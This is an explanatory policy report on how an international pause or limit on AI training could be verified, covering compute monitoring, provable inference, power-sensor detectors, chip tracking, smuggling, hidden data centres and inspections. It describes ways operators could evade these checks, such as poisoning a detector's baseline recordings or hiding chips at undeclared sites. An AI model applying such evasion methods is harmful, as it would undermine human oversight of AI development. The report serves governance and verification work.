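A simpler approach is to slow the connections between groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. The slow links could still carry text replies, but not the far larger corrections that distributed training needs. The newer low-traffic training methods weaken this limit, and a single group can train alone. At the speeds used above, 128 H100s would reach 10²³ FLOP in a little over three weeks and 10²⁴ in about seven and a half months. Slow links would make a frontier-sized run very difficult, but they could not enforce limits as low as MIRI's.

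*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* adds another measure, wiping the chips' memory every few minutes. A wipe would destroy new versions of a model before the operator could finish copying them to the machines that serve customers. A verifier can check a wipe by filling the memory with random data and asking for a value that the machine can calculate only if it still holds all that data. The post's guess is that wipes alone would probably make training infeasible with today's algorithms, and that developers would need at least a year to find a way round them. According to the post, governments would probably take around a year to put such measures in place, so wipes could not stop training at short notice.

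By the summer of 2026, engineers were building parts of this system. Amodo, a hardware firm, was combining network taps with recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing was running a test site with H100 servers inside a research cluster, where a government-funded team of attackers controlled the test plan and published both failures and successes. Nobody had yet shown that the combined system works across a whole data centre whose owner is trying to cheat.

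### Proof without a trusted room

Recomputation requires a facility that both sides trust with the model, and cryptography offers a way to avoid this. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a company commit to one model and then prove mathematically that this model produced a given reply. Anthropic names compliance with AI pacing rules as one possible use.

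In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reported that the best methods for producing these proofs were thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. Proving only a sample of replies, such as one in a thousand, would add roughly 7 to 10 percent to the compute used for inference, whereas rerunning the same sample would add about 0.1 percent.

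The extra overhead might be worthwhile between rival states, because a proof doesn't give the other side access to the model. But it shows only that a certain model produced a certain reply, and the chips might have been training something else in the same hour.

### Listening to the power supply

A sensor on a chip's power cable can gather evidence of what the chip is doing without relying on the operator's software. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the supply cable of one H200 GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, answering requests or training.

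Earlier detectors learned to tell training from inference using labelled examples. Two 2026 studies that Kimpson cites, one by Gargiulo and Kulp and one by Rahman and Tajdari, reached 97 and 98 percent accuracy. Detection fell as low as 43 percent against some disguises the detectors had not seen before, although Gargiulo and Kulp recovered most of the loss with a second test. Kimpson's detector learned only what permitted work looks like and flagged everything else. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including when training alternated with inference or ran beside it on the same chip. In a continuous test it caught all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

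These are the best measured results for any method in this field, but they come from one chip and a small model of 168 million parameters. Kimpson did not test an operator who studied the detector and adjusted the disguise to evade it. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The per-chip rate is uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. Auditors could also look for simultaneous alarms on many chips, which a large training run would cause.

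Kimpson found a more serious weakness in the recordings of permitted work. If an operator trains during the recording, the detector learns to accept training as normal. Adding 18 windows of training (a minute and a half) to the 340 that set the alarm threshold (about half an hour) completely hid one disguised run. The detector still caught undisguised training, so a routine test would not have exposed the fault. Inspectors would have to make the recordings themselves and be sure of what the chip was running at the time.

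A rival could use the sensor to see when a chip was busy and roughly what kind of work it was doing, without seeing the model or the data. Inspectors could install the sensors without waiting for new chips, but first somebody has to repeat the experiment with large models on many connected chips.

### Checking training that is allowed

Many proposals permit some training, so auditors would have to check that each run was the one the developer declared. Yonadav Shavit set out the basic scheme in 2023. Software on the chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's parameters while the developer kept a record of the whole run, including its code and data. Inspectors would later check that the snapshots matched the record.

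Auditors can test the record by rerunning part of it. They start from the parameters saved at one point, run the declared code on the declared data for a stretch of training, and check whether the result matches the next saved point. Rerunning 1 percent of a 10²⁴ FLOP run would take about 7,000 chip-hours, or seven hours on 1,000 H100s, so the computing required is not the main obstacle.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, because the evidence includes the training code, the data and a partly trained model, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore proposes rerunning the work only in a data centre that every party trusts not to leak, and no two rivals have built one. Rounding differences also build up during training, so auditors must tolerate some mismatch between the rerun and the original, and an operator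 might hide small changes within it.

Auditors would also have to catch compute structuring, which means splitting a large training run into smaller workloads to avoid detection. Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that they probably could, under realistic assumptions about what cloud companies can observe. Their method depends on the cloud companies' cooperation, which a government that had ordered the splitting would not allow.

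*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* assesses 20 mechanisms and rates cryptographic proof of training among the least mature. For now, a permitted run would need people on site to check it, as the MIRI draft requires.

### Security built into the chips

Chips could also record their own activity. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for its operations, memory use, connections and power, but Nvidia added them for debugging, and an operator can access them through the chip's built-in software.

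Engineers have proposed stronger designs. One would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works. The blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes another design, which would add a separate "guarantee processor" that monitors what goes in and out of the AI chip and issues receipts for the work. These processors could combine detailed receipts into a single broad one, such as a statement that a group of chips stayed below a FLOP limit.

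If such chips worked, they would come closest to what negotiators want, because they could measure a run's total directly, without sampling, and show a rival only the agreed conclusion. But each side has to trust the hardware. A state with its own laboratories and physical possession of the chips could try to tamper with them. It may also suspect that the country that made them has hidden something inside, and nobody can patch a malicious change to the silicon after the chip has left the factory. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single technique that could give enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

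*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* proposes a more modest standard, which requires only that inspectors can see when a chip has been tampered with, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's seals allow for nuclear equipment. On-chip metering still had no working prototype when that survey appeared in April 2026. The survey cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to spread. On that estimate, a pause that began in 2027 could not rely on them.

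### Switching the chips off

Inspectors can check a shutdown with tools they already have. An electricity meter at the gate would register the drop in power at once. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates power monitoring as good enough today for coarse detection. Power monitoring is poor at telling AI training from a climate simulation, but that doesn't matter if the site is supposed to draw almost no power. The meter would reveal no secrets about models or customers.

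In the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty signed today would probably mean closing data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. On this view, the newer tools would let the data centres reopen. The state of the prototypes supports this conclusion, at least for a strict pause between rival countries.

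Shutting down all the chips would deprive people and businesses of the AI services they now use, and companies of the revenue from those services. Governments could reduce these losses by shutting down only some of the chips, which would also make the accounts for the rest easier to balance. If auditors can't rule out that 6 percent of running chips are being used to cheat, halving the number of running chips would halve the number that might be misused without detection.

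A shutdown is also quick to reverse, and the idle chips would become "dry tinder". Larsen, who credits that objection to Tom Davidson, suggests that an agreement could address it by limiting the amount of computing power itself. Verifiers would then have to count chips and perhaps remove or destroy some of them, which is slower than a shutdown but harder to undo.

### Whether to build inference-only checks first

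Few people work in this field. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, counted about 40 at the first workshop on verifying AI treaties. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), on the wider subject of trustworthy evidence about AI systems, drew over 100 researchers and engineers in May. What they work on first could therefore decide which agreements governments can verify in the next few years.

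*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's long-range plan, recommends building inference-only checks first and verified training later. The reasons are mostly practical. Auditors can rerun a reply far more easily than a training run, and if all training is banned, they have less to classify. The ban would also cover small experiments, most of which involve some training. This partly addresses Lifland's worry that delaying only the big training runs would let unused research ideas pile up and cause a burst of progress when the runs resumed. However, existing models could still do research during the ban.

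In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (1 December 2026), Lui warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into inference-only checks. She does not call them useless or propose going straight to training verification, which she considers arguably harder. Her caution makes sense because the value of these checks depends on what governments agree to. They suit a complete halt to training, but Amodei's proposals and the AI Futures Project's compute shares would both let companies keep training, and much safety research needs to train models too. If engineers built only inference checks, negotiators would have to choose between banning all training and permitting it unverified.

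The disagreement affects less of the engineering than it seems to, because network taps, memory wipes and a secure facility for rerunning work would serve both purposes. Amodo describes some tools as general and others as tied to a single claim. It seems sensible to build the shared parts first and finish the inference checks soonest, since an emergency halt would need those checks most. Work on rerunning training should start at the same time because it will take longer.

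### Chips missing from the register

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that verifiers can check the amount and allocation of computing power now or soon. But the amount is only as accurate as the register, because every method described here checks chips that somebody has declared or that the verifiers already know about. Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared chips entirely from the scope of their design.

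A few undeclared chips can matter more than errors in accounting for the declared ones. One thousand undeclared H100s would take about a month to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and every declared chip could pass every test during that month.

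## Finding chips and data centres that were not declared

Verifiers can look for undeclared chips by following each chip from the factory to its buyer, or by searching for buildings where someone might be running chips. Following chips is more dependable for chips not yet made, because so few companies can make them. About 20 million AI chips already exist, and verifiers would have to look for some of these with satellites, electricity records and public documents.

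Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of any limit on AI hardware into three problems: stopping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, making sure new chips reach only monitored sites, and finding existing chips that someone has kept back. They then consider how each problem changes as algorithms improve and the forbidden training run gets smaller. Inspectors can monitor a chip they know about, or cut its power, however low the limit is, and new chips will keep coming from the same few factories. But hidden chips become harder to find, because a small site looks like an ordinary building and inspectors would have a great many buildings to rule out.

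One review of eight proposals concludes that the search for hidden chips would fail first, although most of the proposals concentrate on monitored chips. The review covers only technical feasibility, not legal or commercial obstacles, and does not explain how the United States and China would check each other's policing.

### Following chips from the factory

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on silicon. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

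Koopmanschap and Barten would have verifiers record each AI chip when a factory makes it and follow it through testing, packaging and installation at a monitored site. Governments would normally bar chips from going anywhere else, and would halt production at any factory that verifiers could not track. A factory for frontier chips is too large and complex to build in secret today and, in their view, will remain so for the next few years. Even if simpler chips became good enough, a secret factory would be easier to find than the data centre using its chips.

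Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post about the AI Futures Project's plan by a contributor to it, calls control of the chip supply easy. It may be technically easy, but China would have to let American inspectors into its own chipmaker, SMIC, and the United States would have to let Chinese inspectors into Intel's factories.

Verifiers could trace existing chips mainly through sales records. Scher and colleagues propose collecting these from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Governments might also buy broken chips cheaply and certify that they were destroyed, so that nobody could repair them for use at a secret site.

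Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as an approximate upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

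The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. According to Astral Codex Ten, it estimates that verifiers could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, because most are in giant data centres and customer records would lead to most of the rest. The missing 1.5 percent of 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000. Nobody has tried such a search with government powers, so both figures are informed guesses.

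Knowing who owns a chip is also less useful than knowing where it is, because an owner with a clear purchase record could still cheat by moving some chips before inspectors arrived. Epoch AI has identified the sites of only about 15 percent of the 20.2 million chips, although it looked only for large, visible facilities.

### What smuggling shows about tracking

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Smugglers have moved large numbers of them anyway, and their success is the best available evidence of how well chip tracking works when people try to defeat it.

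Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken about 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

Court cases and news reports describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips, mostly from two cases. American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent servers on to China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Most of these allegations remain unproven, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China.

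Epoch AI reached its total by two methods. In the first, it adjusted the known cases for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. In the second, it multiplied the likely number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each might sell, which gave about 700,000. The weakest step is the assumption about undetected smuggling. Epoch AI's median guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that a quarter of diverted computing power is detected, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible.

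Other researchers' totals are similar to Epoch AI's, partly because they share methods and data. Grunewald and Fist, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organisation, estimated that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024. The newsletter ChinaTalk published an estimate of about 452,000 H100-equivalents in total through 2025. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI adapted its dealer calculation from CNAS.

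Inspections by manufacturers have not always prevented diversion. One broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia staff, but Epoch AI lists the order's 2,400 chips among those diverted.

A joint pause should make smuggling harder. Selling these chips is not illegal in China, so dealers there can advertise them openly, and journalists found dozens doing so. If China joined a pause, its police would be looking for the same chips as American officials. That would deter a company smuggling for profit, but not a government hiding chips for its own project. Owners of chips already smuggled into China might leave them out of the opening declaration to avoid revealing their suppliers, so negotiators might have to offer an amnesty to get those chips onto the register.

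CNAS (2025) recommends that chip designers add software that lets owners prove their chips are not in China. The US government could require this proof from foreign buyers as a condition of export. Under a pause, the same software could show that chips were still at their registered sites. If a chip stopped responding, the register would show its last owner, but investigators would still have to find the chip.

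Chinese customers can also rent chips in other countries. American rules generally allow this, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves it out. The chips may be on a register in Malaysia, for example, while a developer in China uses them for training. Verifiers would need the cloud company's records to discover this.

### Looking for the buildings

Researchers can already find and measure large data centres from public information. Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, satellite images and earlier research, then estimates their size from building permits, company statements and more images. The estimates depend heavily on visible cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat. For example, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google site in Nebraska had 199,000 H100-equivalents in September 2026, with 237 megawatts (MW) of power for its computers.

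These methods work best when owners are not trying to hide. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI relied partly on satellite images of gas turbines and partly on Elon Musk's own posts to conclude that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors were running at Colossus 2. Even lawful projects can be hard to identify, because developers often use holding companies with uninformative names. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* gives the example of Wildcat LLC, which belonged to Meta.

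Thermal cameras can help show whether a known site is running. SatVu (2025), a British satellite company, published a thermal image of a data centre in Rockdale, Texas, that distinguishes objects about 3.5 metres across. The image shows heat from the cooling systems and electrical substations in near real time. The site belongs to a bitcoin-mining company, though, so such an image can confirm that computers are running but not that they contain AI chips.

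Smaller sites have fewer distinctive features. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Other users with similar power needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a building of about 2,000 square metres | Bitcoin mines, factories, large hospitals and university campuses |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, also common on offices and hotels | Supermarkets, cold stores, telephone exchanges |
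| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | Millions of businesses |

The cooling equipment looks ordinary at the two smaller sizes, but at the largest it is unusual for the building. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten put the practical limit of detection at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW. They support this with a small 2025 test by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below that size, which used 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Because the test included no data centres between 3.2 and 10 MW, the program's true limit could be anywhere in that range.

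Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their 10,000 figure rests on this single analysis. Smaller sites might be detectable with more effort, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers. The usefulness of searching a whole country would also depend on how often a program mistook ordinary buildings for data centres. A 1 percent error rate across a million buildings would give inspectors 10,000 false leads.

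A data centre small enough to escape satellite detection will also be able to hold more computing power over time, because satellites detect cooling equipment, whose size depends on electricity use, and newer chips do more work per watt. A load of 10 MW would run about 8,000 H100-equivalents at the Omaha site's current efficiency, and about 23,000 at the efficiency Epoch AI projects for the site in late 2028. If chip tracking worked well once a pause began, violators could hide only chips they already had, but those chips would be more efficient if the pause started later.

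Power companies could search their records for customers whose demand stays high and almost constant day and night. This would narrow the list of suspects but not identify AI sites, because other data centres, cryptocurrency mines and many factories also run around the clock. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 MW worldwide at between 335 and 1,325, though it probably leaves out some in China. Officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone.

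*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) argues for combining imperfect methods so that one can catch what another misses. A building that looks ordinary from above might still use a suspicious amount of electricity. If satellites and power records each had an independent 50 percent chance of revealing a site, together they would have a 75 percent chance. But a determined violator could defeat both by generating its own power and disguising the cooling equipment.

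### Sites that someone is hiding

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that verifiers could not completely rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. A government could close its airspace to foreign aircraft, order its power companies to withhold records and keep construction documents secret. Satellites would still pass overhead, but the builders could predict when they would do so.

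A factory that already uses a lot of electricity would be a good place to hide a data centre. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody had secretly converted one. Buried power lines could also hide a data centre's electricity supply, but Scher and colleagues doubt that any large data centres now use them.

Underground sites would be hidden from cameras, but they would still have to get rid of their heat. Ground sensors could detect vibrations from fans and compressors, but only from nearby, and the operator could dampen the vibrations. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search for sites. Intercepting communications would help little, because the heavy data traffic of a training run stays inside the building.

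*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Undersea cables could supply the 150 to 200 MW needed, and seawater would cool the chips. Repairs would be much harder, because technicians have to clean and reconnect optical cables by hand. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rose in proportion to the number of chips, a site with 100,000 would have about one every half hour.

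A data centre on the seabed would be hard to detect once it was running. Its heat would rarely change the surface visibly, except in shallow, calm water, and investigators who heard its machinery might struggle to identify it. Construction would be easier to notice, since only about 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power cables and they carry tracking transponders. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheating state would be more likely to build underground or disguise a site on land. That seems right, since a land site would be easier to repair and might be no easier to find.

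A violator could also hide chips at a site that inspectors already know about. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists three ways: mixing unreported chips with declared ones in a server room, keeping them in an area that supposedly has none, and building a secret room. In each case the site's heat and power use would look normal for a data centre, so inspectors would have to go inside and count the chips.

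### What intelligence agencies could add

Intelligence agencies can recruit informants, break into computers and intercept orders for equipment, and none of these methods depends on what a site looks like. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists intelligence work as one of six largely independent ways to check compliance. A state may be able to do this work without the other side's consent, but the paper describes its effectiveness as unclear. It treats satellite images and public records as less robust supplements.

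There is little public evidence about these agencies, but the Supermicro case suggests that governments sometimes know more than they reveal. According to Epoch AI, the US Commerce Department put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before prosecutors published their allegations. Yet prosecutors say that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025 alone, so officials either did not know in time or could not stop the shipments.

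Strider (2025), a commercial intelligence company, and a non-profit partner documented more than 250 specialised AI data centres in China. The Washington Times (2025) reported their finding that an underwater centre off Hainan was running AI assistants based on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Hainan site was a commercial project that its operator had publicised, so finding it is little evidence that anyone could find a secret one. No intelligence agency is publicly known to have discovered a covert AI training site. There may be none, or agencies may have missed them or kept their discoveries secret.

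### How long a hidden site would need

The number of chips a violator can hide determines its breakout time. At 40 percent of their advertised speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the main limit in MIRI's draft treaty, would take them about 250,000 seconds, or three days. Ten times as many chips would finish in a tenth of the time:

| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
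|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

These times assume that the site is ready when the pause begins. A violator that still had to build one would need longer and might be easier to catch during construction. Faults and failed experiments would also add time. But training in 8-bit arithmetic could halve these times, and a violator could combine several sites. Ten sites with 10,000 chips each would approach the speed of one site with 100,000, with some loss from communication between them, and each would stay close to the limit of satellite detection.

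Searching for buildings would do little to enforce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, because the 1,000 chips that could exceed it in a month would fit in a building that looks like an ordinary office from above. Enforcing such a low limit would depend almost entirely on tracing chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also favours tracking chips over data centres, partly because around 500 existing data centres already have enough power to host a sizeable cluster.

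A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is much easier to enforce. A site just small enough to escape detection would need eight years to exceed it, and a hidden site with 100,000 chips would need more than nine months. To exceed it within 90 days, a violator would need about 325,000 H100s, roughly half the number that Epoch AI thinks smugglers took to China. A large state might manage that, but few others could.

A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP is less secure. A violator could reach it within 90 days on about 32,000 H100s, a number in the range that Koopmanschap and Barten say verifiers could not rule out. Smaller violators would also remain a problem for longer, because 10,000 chips would be enough to break the limit in less than a year.

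The AI Futures Project is less worried about hidden chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, it calculates that a project using the missing 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Breaking a training limit is much easier, since 300,000 H100s could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run in a little over three months. The group's plan lets monitored companies keep developing better AI, so a secret project would have to overtake them. During a complete pause, the legal models would stop improving, and a secret project could catch up and pass them sooner.

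## Inspecting data centres and laboratories

Sales records and satellites can lead verifiers to a data centre, but inspectors have to go inside to count its chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as ready to use, though it is labour-intensive and does not provide continuous monitoring. Inspecting the laboratories where researchers plan and run experiments would also need no new technology, but it would expose far more secrets.

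### Inside a declared data centre

Inspectors would begin by comparing the building, its equipment and its wiring with the design its owner has declared, a check that Harack, Trager and colleagues propose in *Verification for International AI Governance*. The comparison could reveal a hidden room or an extra row of servers. It is less reliable for finding very small devices, and Harack and colleagues warn that miniaturisation allows kinds of cheating that earlier arms inspectors never had to consider.

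The inspectors would then count and tag the chips so that they could recognise each one on the next visit. Nvidia's H100 has a secret key built into its hardware that can identify it electronically, although researchers still debate how secure such keys are. A cheaper method is to stick glitter on the chip and photograph the random pattern, which is very hard to copy.

Counting chips is much faster than checking them for tampering. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s, eight to a server, and an inspector needs two minutes to check a server's tags. Ten inspectors would finish in about a week. If they also had to open every server, at half an hour each, they would need almost four months. They could instead open a random sample of 300, which would give about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered server if the operator had altered 1 percent of them. But that 1 percent would contain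 1,000 chips, enough to exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about a month.

Seals and cameras cover the time between inspections. A seal shows whether somebody has opened a cabinet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that international inspectors install their own cameras facing the chips, and that both sides watch the entrances. It estimates that joint monitoring of the entrances would take less than two years to set up. These measures can show that nobody has added, removed or modified a chip, but not whether the chip is training a model or serving one.

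Power and network meters come closer to showing what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues propose using power readings to check that the declared work adds up to the total the chips could have done. But the United Nations brief notes that a meter cannot show what computation is being run, and MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verification warns that such indirect methods are hard to make reliable against someone determined to fool them.

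According to Harack and colleagues, someone who samples a chip's power use a thousand times a second can sometimes extract the data it is processing, but totals for a whole site don't carry the same risk. Inspectors would therefore have to agree in advance how detailed their meters could be.

Unannounced visits make it riskier to alter the hardware, but they are poor at catching short training runs. If inspectors came at random times, once every 30 days on average, they would have a 62 percent chance of arriving during a 29-day run, a 28 percent chance for a ten-day run, and about a 1 percent chance for a seven-hour run, which is long enough for a large site to pass MIRI's limit. Even inspectors who arrived in time would see only busy chips. To tell whether the work was allowed, they would need the site's records and perhaps a rerun of some of the work.

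Harack and colleagues conclude that nobody could repeatedly examine every chip in the world. They would use inspectors intensively when a site first joined, and afterwards for random checks, suspected violations and repairs. Repairs need inspectors because replacing a failed chip gives an operator a legitimate reason to open a sealed cabinet.

### What nuclear inspectors have managed

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors audit each country's accounts of its material, visit sites, review camera footage and take samples from surfaces and surroundings. Scher and colleagues note that more than 23,000 seals protect material and equipment at nuclear facilities.

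The IAEA's record is much better at declared sites than at hidden ones. In the 1980s Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme while the agency regularly checked its declared material, and the programme's full extent became known only after the 1991 Gulf War. In North Korea, by contrast, samples taken in 1992 suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. To resolve the discrepancy, the agency asked to inspect two more sites, but it could not force access when North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

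Inspectors looking for AI training would lack one of the tools that worked in North Korea. Plutonium leaves traces that a laboratory can date and identify years later, but a chip keeps no trace of a training run once the operator has wiped its memory. Inspectors would therefore depend on records and sensors already in place during the run.

New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. The two countries carried out more than 300 before the pandemic halted them in March 2020, and they never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026) describes how this ended the last binding arrangement under which the two countries showed each other their strategic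 forces. The inspections had worked well for about nine years, but they did not survive the collapse of the political relationship.

Counting warheads is also easier than checking what a chip is doing. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is a closer comparison. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* explains that the treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. The Americans needed special equipment at a Soviet factory to confirm that the missiles leaving it were legal. Engineers had begun developing the verification methods years before the governments signed. The two missiles did differ physically, whereas the same chip may do permitted work and then prohibited work an hour later.

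### The challenge inspections nobody has requested

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a site where another party suspects a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member request one at any facility in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused country cannot refuse. The treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), must proceed unless three-quarters of its executive council votes within 12 hours to stop it. The inspection can last up to 84 hours.

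Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention have achieved a lot. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use* reports that members have verifiably destroyed more than 98 percent of the world's chemical weapons stockpiles since the treaty took effect. But as of Scher's June 2026 review, no member had ever used its right to a challenge inspection.

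The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Cuba accused the United States of violating it at Guantánamo Bay, but neither accuser requested an inspection. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, gives three considerations that affect any decision to request one: politics, the need to protect intelligence sources, and fear of retaliation. A request is a formal accusation. The evidence behind it may come from an informant or an intercepted call that the accuser wants to keep secret, and the accused country can respond by demanding to inspect one of the accuser's own sites.

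A request can also backfire, because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the country that asked for it and help the accused. Tucker thought inspectors were unlikely to find conclusive proof, such as filled munitions, though they might find a pattern of suspicious discrepancies. He also worried that a badly run first inspection would make the treaty less effective at deterring cheating. These risks give every member a reason to let another go first, and the longer the right goes unused, the more provocative its first use will seem.

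After a chlorine attack on the Syrian town of Douma killed about 43 people in April 2018, the United States, France and Britain fired more than 100 missiles at three Syrian sites instead of requesting a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) argues that they should have requested one. One target, the Barzah research centre, had already passed two OPCW inspections. Syria had postponed the first, citing security, which gave it more than five weeks' notice, and the inspectors did not see every area. The three governments evidently trusted their own intelligence more than the inspection results.

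A challenge inspection would have given Syria less time to prepare, but it might still have been inconclusive. Greengarden suspects that Barzah held chlorine, which is legal for industry and counts as a chemical weapon only if someone intends to use it as one. Inspectors verifying a pause on AI training would have the same difficulty with chips, which can be used for both permitted and banned work.

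Delays would be a bigger problem for AI inspections than for chemical ones. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors land before letting them into the suspected site. Ten thousand H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 70 hours, which would leave the operator more than a day to copy the model elsewhere and wipe the chips.

The Arms Control Association (2021) has urged members to set a precedent by using challenge inspections. For an AI agreement, it would probably be better to give each side a quota of visits to sites of its choosing. New START worked this way, and its inspectors visited every year without anyone having to allege a violation. Negotiators would still have to agree on the number of visits, which the United States and the Soviet Union failed to do in 1963. They could keep challenge inspections for sites outside the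 quota, but they should not count on anyone using them.

### Inspectors inside the laboratory

Some inspectors work full-time at the sites they inspect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978 to observe daily operations, and American meat producers may not slaughter animals unless a federal inspector is on site. Resident inspectors can learn what is normal at a plant and notice when something changes, but they can also miss serious problems. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, acid ate a deep cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel over several years while resident inspectors worked there, and plant workers didn't discover it until 2002.

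Scher suggests putting full-time auditors in the organisations most likely to conduct forbidden AI research. Choussat and Khoja (2026), of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, proposed a much broader version called whole-lab inspection that August in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside leading AI companies in each other's countries. They could walk through the offices and data centres, question staff, and read the company's messages, work logs, code and computing records. They would see about as much as the company's head of security but could not change anything.

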